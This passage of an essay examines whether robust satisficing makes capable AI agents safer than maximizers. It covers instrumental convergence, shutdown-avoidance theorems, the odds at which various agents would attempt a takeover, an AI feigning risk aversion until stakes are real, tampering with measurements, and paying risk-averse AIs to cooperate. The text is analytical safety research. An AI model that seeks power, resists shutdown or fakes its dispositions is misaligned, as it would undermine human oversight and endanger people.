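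Other descriptions don't help us predict what an agent will do. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. It looks like a victim of a money pump, but we could also say that it valued bananas most at first, carrots most later, and apples most at the end. Since utilities chosen after the fact can fit any behavior, Bales concludes that we can't make predictions without some independent knowledge of what the agent is likely to want.

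For rules that use no probabilities, the most important result is the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem*. A policy is *dominated* if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Suppose there are finitely many states and options, each outcome has a definite utility, and the agent can choose at random among its options. Then every undominated policy maximizes expected utility under some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further technical conditions, and some undominated policies may only be limits of policies that maximize expected utility.

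Each option in the running example is best under some prior. A is best under the original guess, and B is best under the most pessimistic of the three distributions. C is best if State 1 has a probability of 0.4, State 3 has 0.5 and the other two have 0.05 each. Its expected utility is then 64, compared with 54 for B and 45 for A. So the agents that picked B by maximin and C by minimax regret each made a choice that some maximizer would also have made.

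A satisficer may not be a coherent maximizer. Suppose a fourth option yields 78, 52, 27 and 22 in the four states. None of the other three options dominates it, but tossing a fair coin between A and B gives a higher average in every state: 80, 52.5, 27.5 and 22.5. So no prior makes the fourth option best, but a satisficer with a threshold of 20 could choose it.

The theorem guarantees a prior for each decision problem, but the prior may differ from one problem to the next. The maximin agent switched from B to A when a bonus of 100 was added to both options in States 2, 3 and 4. Under any given prior, the bonus raises both options' expected utility by the same amount, so no single prior makes B better without the bonus and A better with it. An observer who inferred a prior from the first choice would predict the second one wrongly.

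Considering decisions together removes some of these conflicts. Suppose a MaxMinEU agent holds two bets on the same draw from the urn, one on black and one on "red or yellow". Together they pay exactly $100 whatever happens. If the agent considers each bet separately, it will pay $1 to exchange black for red and another $1 to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". The new pair also pays exactly $100, so the agent has lost $2. If it considers the bets together, it sees that the exchanges gain nothing and refuses to pay.

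So a robust agent that chose one undominated policy for its whole life would act as a maximizer with one prior, usually a pessimistic one. This is the strongest sense in which robust agents are coherent maximizers. But Savage thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to plan on that scale. Real agents divide their lives into smaller problems, and a robust agent may then act as a maximizer with a different prior in each.

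### Whether satisficers would turn themselves into maximizers

An agent that can rewrite its own program might change its decision rule. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer that wants its expected utility to reach a threshold. One easy way to reach it is to become a maximizer with the same utility function, because a maximizer's expected utility is at least as high unless others penalize it for being a maximizer.

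A commenter describes a case where a satisficer has to change to meet her own threshold. Sally is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold by becoming a maximizer.

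She could also do so by adopting a policy of refusing the 9. She would still be a satisficer, but in this game she would act exactly like a maximizer. If her threshold were 8.5, she would need to do neither. The argument therefore shows that satisficers must maximize when their threshold is as high as the best they can achieve. Below that level, a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer but has no particular reason to. That possibility is still a problem for anyone who hopes to make an AI system safe by having it satisfice, because the system's behavior depends on how it chooses among acceptable options.

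Applying the threshold to the number of paperclips instead of to expected utility changes how the agent treats long shots. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10, so it would satisfy Sally. An agent that values each of the first nine paperclips but none after that would consider the gamble almost worthless. But this second agent is already a maximizer, and Armstrong points out that it might count its paperclips obsessively to make sure it had enough.

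In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent that does resist the change because it wants its expected utility to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose it can take actions worth 0, 5 or 10, and wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent must decide in advance what to choose from each remaining pair. If it always picks the better action, it averages (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3, which is too high. Only two of its eight deterministic policies work. One is to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and the other reverses all three choices. Both average 5 and are cycles like the taxi rider's, so no expected utility maximizer with strict preferences among the three actions would follow them.

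Ordinary satisficers, by contrast, have no upper limit on expected utility, so they always accept a maximizer's choice if they accept anything. But an upper limit does not make an agent safe. Armstrong admits that an agent with one could follow an extreme plan and mix in enough deliberate waste to bring its expected utility back into range. It may also avoid information that would move its expected utility out of range.

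Armstrong's argument also depends on the satisficer trusting a single set of probabilities. Suppose a robust satisficer in the running example wants an expected utility of at least 50 under each of its three distributions. If it became a maximizer that relied on the best guess, it would choose A, whose expected utility is only 31.5 under the most pessimistic distribution, so it should reject that change. It could accept becoming a MaxMinEU agent, which would choose B and have an expected utility of at least 51.5 under every distribution. But that agent would keep looking for ways to improve its worst case even after reaching 50.

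## Whether robust satisficers would still seek power

An agent that always tries to improve its worst case has a reason to gather spare supplies, allies and control over whatever might go wrong. If robust agents behave this way, a world that is hard to model would not make advanced AI less likely to seek power. Half of premise 5 would then fail, even if capable agents stopped maximizing based on a best guess.

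### Means that suit almost any end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected such systems to protect their goals from modification, defend themselves from harm and acquire resources. He relied partly on the idea behind coherence arguments, since he thought self-improving systems would turn their goals into utility functions and come to act like rational economic agents.

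The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis of instrumental convergence its standard form in 2012. He argued that some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, for example, can make more of them if nobody switches it off.

An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, so Bostrom's inference from usefulness to pursuit has a gap. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other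 people and the law. Very few of the people who want a salary also want to rule the world, so an argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and gives less weight to later rewards. They define a state's power as the best future reward the agent could get from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

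To compare two actions, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and swap its rewards among the states in every possible way. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with the states relabeled, then the first action is optimal in at least as many of these versions as the second. Shutdown is a single state that leads only to itself, so an agent that stays on usually has a copy of that future available, along with others.

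For example, a robot can accept shutdown, or stay on and then choose between outcomes Y and Z. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 6 and 1 to these three outcomes. The last three columns give the chance that each kind of agent stays on, with a threshold of 5 for both satisficers.

| Shutdown | Y | Z | Maximizer | Satisficer that picks at random | Satisficer that prefers shutdown if acceptable |
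|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The maximizer stays on two times in three, and so does a satisficer that picks at random among the good-enough outcomes. An agent seeking the *lowest* utility would stay on just as often. The tendency arises because two of the three outcomes involve staying on, and it has little to do with how hard the agent tries.

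Turner and Prasad Tadepalli developed this point in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision rule *retargetable* if changing a parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This rule optimizes nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. They prove that retargetability is enough to produce a tendency toward larger sets of outcomes, and so toward staying on.

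They also describe a "stubborn" rule, which chooses A whatever the parameter is and so is not retargetable. The satisficer in the table's last column is partly stubborn. It looks beyond its default only when the default falls short, so it stays on one time in three.

How much protection this gives depends on the threshold. Suppose the robot has nine outcomes besides shutdown, all with different utilities. A maximizer stays on nine times in ten. A satisficer that defaults to shutdown stays on half the time if five of the ten utilities are good enough, but nine times in ten if only the highest is good enough. The order of search also matters for Simon's satisficer, which takes the first acceptable option it finds. Its choices match the last column if it considers shutdown first, but it stays on in all six rows if it considers shutdown last. A satisficer with a safe default might still turn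 itself into a maximizer.

### What the counting leaves out

These averages treat every way of assigning the utilities as equally likely, and they depend on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad uses this dependence in an example called Dreamland, where designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can never leave the network, but if the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. In the robot's case, splitting shutdown into four versions would make both the maximizer and the random satisficer stay on only one time in three.

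If that prediction is right, the danger is easy to remove. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep are all much alike, counting states was always a poor guide. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to the second answer. Robust satisficers that counted states had the same problem.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old woman across the street would rob her if the values of the two outcomes were swapped, but it is not mere luck that most people don't have those values. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others. Turner, in a forum post about *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, says that the original paper mistakenly treats reward as the thing a trained agent tries to obtain.

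Because of these objections, the theorem can't be used to predict how trained systems will behave. Its lesson about satisficing still holds, because none of the objections gives a reason to think a satisficer is safer than a maximizer with the same goals.

### Three kinds of power

Part of the disagreement is about what power means. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three kinds:

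- *Resource control* is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, including money, materials and other people's decisions. A president has a great deal of it.
- *Goal-robust power* is being well placed to achieve a particular goal however events turn out. If two people take the same bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power.
- *Goal-agnostic power* is being well placed to achieve many different goals. An observer who does not know what an agent wants can use it to guess what the agent will do.

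The three don't always occur together. A president has enormous control over resources, but being president would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid the press. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems would cross the street for $10 million but might not spend years earning it.

Levinstein and Rushing think that an agent with a distant goal will generally seek the second kind, because it cannot work out every step in advance. A chess player who cannot foresee the endgame takes the center, which helps against most of what the opponent might do. Unpredictability strengthens the case. If the traveler knew that the bus would break down, booking a taxi would be enough, but a traveler who does not know what will go wrong is better off carrying money, which also helps if the flight leaves early or the luggage disappears.

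"Robust Satisficing versus Maximizing for Capable Agents in Unpredictable Worlds" is agnostic about whether an advanced AI would seek control over resources in a way that threatened humanity, and puts the chance at 25%. The AI's best plan depends on its goals, which nobody knows yet, and on what it starts with. An AI with no physical presence might want people around to trade with. One that wanted to calculate digits of π might rather have a healthy economy that keeps producing better chips than seize the chip factories itself. But an AI might turn aggressive if it saw people as a threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material they also need.

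This agnosticism seems right about taking over the world but too strong about acquiring resources in general. Spare resources and open options are hedges against uncertainty. An agent that does not know which problems it will face is in much the same position as an observer who does not know the agent's goal, so both should expect money, energy and computing power to be useful. Another of Levinstein and Rushing's examples is less reassuring than they intend. Their π-calculating AI might choose a more robust plan than covering the universe in computers, but that plan would still fill the galaxy with hardy microbes that do the calculation.

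Robust satisficing can remove the point at which an agent would otherwise stop acquiring resources. Suppose an agent has to keep a clinic's vaccine refrigerator running during power cuts. By the info-gap measure, fuel for eleven days is more robust than fuel for ten, because it covers longer power cuts, and fuel for a hundred is more robust still. The agent wants only to keep the vaccines cold, but under this rule it always has a reason to buy more fuel. It would stop if its threshold also limited costs. With a budget of $1,000 and fuel at $50 a day, the most robust choice is 20 days' supply. It would also stop if it needed only a 99% chance of success, although an agent under deep uncertainty may have no way to tell when it has reached 99%.

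### Agents with random desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. In any one-off decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse. But when she has three or more acts to choose from, she is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance.

To see why, suppose that how much Sia wants each outcome follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the standard deviation of its expected utility is

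σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

One act leads to a single outcome for certain, another is a coin toss between two outcomes, and a third is an even lottery over four, with no outcome in common. Their standard deviations are σ, 0.71σ and 0.5σ. Sia chooses the certain act about 38% of the time, the coin toss 33% and the lottery 29%. She isn't averse to risk, but a lottery averages several outcomes, so it is less likely than a certain act to be the best or the worst option.

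For a satisficer, the bias depends on the threshold. If an act must have an expected utility at least σ above the average, the three acts qualify 16%, 8% and 2% of the time. If it can be as much as σ below the average, they qualify 84%, 92% and 98% of the time. So a satisficer with a high threshold shares Sia's bias, and one with a low threshold has the opposite bias. We can infer little about takeover from either result. As Gallow notes, a plan to eliminate humanity might leave a great deal to chance, because its success would depend on how people responded.

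Gallow finds two other biases. Sia tends to preserve her desires, at least in simple cases, and she tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. The second bias can lead her to risk death. Suppose she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice again each time she survives. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia who picks a plan at the start and keeps to it will probably play. But the example treats her desires to be alive after different numbers of rounds as unrelated, so it is a poor guide to an agent that wants something only a living agent can bring about.

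Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He studies expected utility maximizers with random utility functions and measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one situation offers everything another does and extends the range in every direction, an agent with random goals is almost certain to prefer the first. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can then predict what such agents will choose.

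Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one to 25%, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is *easy to please*, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, can expect 1 in the first situation and 0.92 in the second. An agent that is *hard to please*, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, can expect 0.11 and 0.25. Agents with modest aims are easy to please, so they mainly want the power to prevent a few bad outcomes. That is less worrying than a desire to reshape the world, unless people may want to bring about one of those outcomes, such as the agent being shut down.

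The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximizer can do no better than absolute power, and it may take large risks to get it if its other prospects are poor. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about AI systems with a good chance of near-total control, and much less informative about systems in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power carries risks and other drawbacks.

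Two papers from autumn 2026 narrow the dispute. *The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow by deriving an incentive to avoid human override from the agent's need to persist, without averaging over possible goals. It concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size is not enough to make a prediction. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* treats the instrumental convergence thesis as conditional and looks for the tendency in training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3. Another model scores the answers to six kinds of task from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.5 or more count as signs of the tendency. The paper asks the right kind of question about real systems, but a model's written answers may not match what it would do with real opportunities.

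### Caution and modest aims

People who hope that robust satisficers will be safe tend to assume that these agents will be both cautious in how they treat uncertainty and modest in how much they want. Suppose an AI can cooperate with people and get 60 for certain, or try to seize control, which yields 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails.

| Agent | When it tries to seize control |
|---|---|
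| Maximizes its average result | If the chance of success is above 6% |
| Maximin | Only if success is certain |
| Maximizes its chance of getting at least 50 | Never has a reason to |
| Maximizes its chance of getting at least 80 | If there is any chance of success |

The maximin agent is cautious but wants as much as it can get, so it holds back only until a takeover is safe. The last two agents have modest aims, but this restrains only the one that can meet its aims by cooperating. The other has nothing to lose by attempting a takeover, like the bettor at the racetrack who needed to win more than $100.

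An unpredictable world weakens both kinds of restraint. If cooperation has a 10% chance of yielding nothing, perhaps because people shut the AI down, the agent that needs 50 will try to seize control once it thinks its chance of success is above 90%. The maximin agent's worst case is now the same whether it cooperates or tries to seize control, so its caution no longer gives it a reason to cooperate.

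### Paying risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that developers train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and pay them for their work, so that a system with the wrong goals would rather keep its pay than gamble on a takeover. The plan uses instrumental convergence to people's advantage, because almost any goal gives an AI some use for money.

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking everything and will get nothing if it fails. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, it will cooperate only if people offer it more than half of everything for certain. If its utility is the square root of its resources, a quarter is enough, since √0.25 = 0.5. Forethought recommends a function that levels off much sooner:

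u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α measures its aversion to risk. An agent with this function does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. The table shows roughly what people would have to offer. The last row uses an α of 0.01.

| Utility function | If payment is certain | If the AI sees a 51% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to resources | 50% of everything | 98% of everything |
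| Square root of resources | 25% of everything | 96% of everything |
| Forethought's function | $70 | $394 |

With a square-root utility function, a little distrust raises the price almost to that of an AI with no risk aversion. Forethought's function avoids this because nothing can be worth more than 1 to the AI, and $394 is already worth 0.98. Spread over time, $394 is about 10 cents a day. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the price would be $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for superhuman work. Too much risk aversion causes a different problem, because with α at 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept a 51% chance of $394.

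The plan works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. Forethought accepts that extremely powerful systems may not think so, and hopes to make deals with weaker ones first. Ambiguity could also make the plan fail. Suppose an AI that follows MaxMinEU puts its chance of a successful takeover between 45% and 55%, and its chance of payment between 30% and 95%. It will rebel whatever people offer, because it compares the lowest chance of each, 45% for takeover and 30% for payment. Forethought suggests that developers build up a long record of paying small sums, which would help raise that 30%.

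A risk-averse AI might also seek control because it is cautious. If it wants paperclips, the small payments it receives could have unpredictable effects on how many paperclips exist centuries from now, and a successful takeover would reduce that uncertainty. It might also want control to prevent catastrophes. Forethought replies that slightly higher pay outweighs the first motive, and that such an AI cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe, which it could do with its pay, as about preventing one. The reply is weaker for an AI whose only goal is human welfare. Forethought admits that this AI might refuse useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. Forethought therefore advises developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximization.

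An AI can consistently prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, so even a clever one need not reason its way out of that preference. Because it maximizes expected utility, the usual money pumps do not work against it, and if it dislikes a gamble, it will also dislike any number of independent repetitions of that gamble. The shape of its utility function makes it safer without requiring it to give up maximizing.

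The most serious doubt is whether risk aversion learned in training would carry over to much higher stakes. Developers can train an AI on gambles for $1,000 and test it on gambles for $100,000, but they cannot safely give it a real chance to take over the world. An AI that already had ambitious goals might pretend to be risk-averse until it saw such a chance. Forethought reports that in its first experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but those stakes were presumably hypothetical, so the result does not settle whether an AI would stay risk-averse when the stakes were real.

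### Target ranges and quantilizers

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents with no objective function to maximize. People give the agent *aspirations*, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into. For example, a system that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing world economic output. Many plans can usually meet such a goal, and the agent uses separate safety criteria to choose among them.

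The project rejects ordinary satisficing because a satisficer still has a function for which more is better, and just stops early. It cites *Goodhart's law*, that a measure usually stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Using a target range doesn't solve this problem by itself, because an agent could keep the recorded temperature within two degrees by tampering with the thermometers. It also doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open. If the robot in the earlier example had to reach a utility between 5 and 7, only the outcome worth 6 would qualify, and the robot would still stay on two times in three. Most of the safety has to come from the criteria for choosing among acceptable plans, which act like the satisficer's default.

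The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a *quantilizer*, which builds the default into a probability distribution. Designers start with a base distribution over actions, such as what a human assistant might do. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and picks among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human:

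probability of an action ≤ base probability / q

Suppose the robot's base distribution gives shutdown a 90% probability and Y and Z 5% each. With q at 50%, the robot accepts shutdown 90% of the time, averaged over the six ways of assigning utilities. With q at 5%, it always picks the best outcome and so accepts shutdown only a third of the time. A small q makes the agent more effective by making it more like a maximizer.

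The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If a human assistant would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q at 1% might do it once in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% for the human and as high as 63% for the quantilizer. The guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where the agent's own model is least reliable and designers may not know what a human would do or whether it would be safe.
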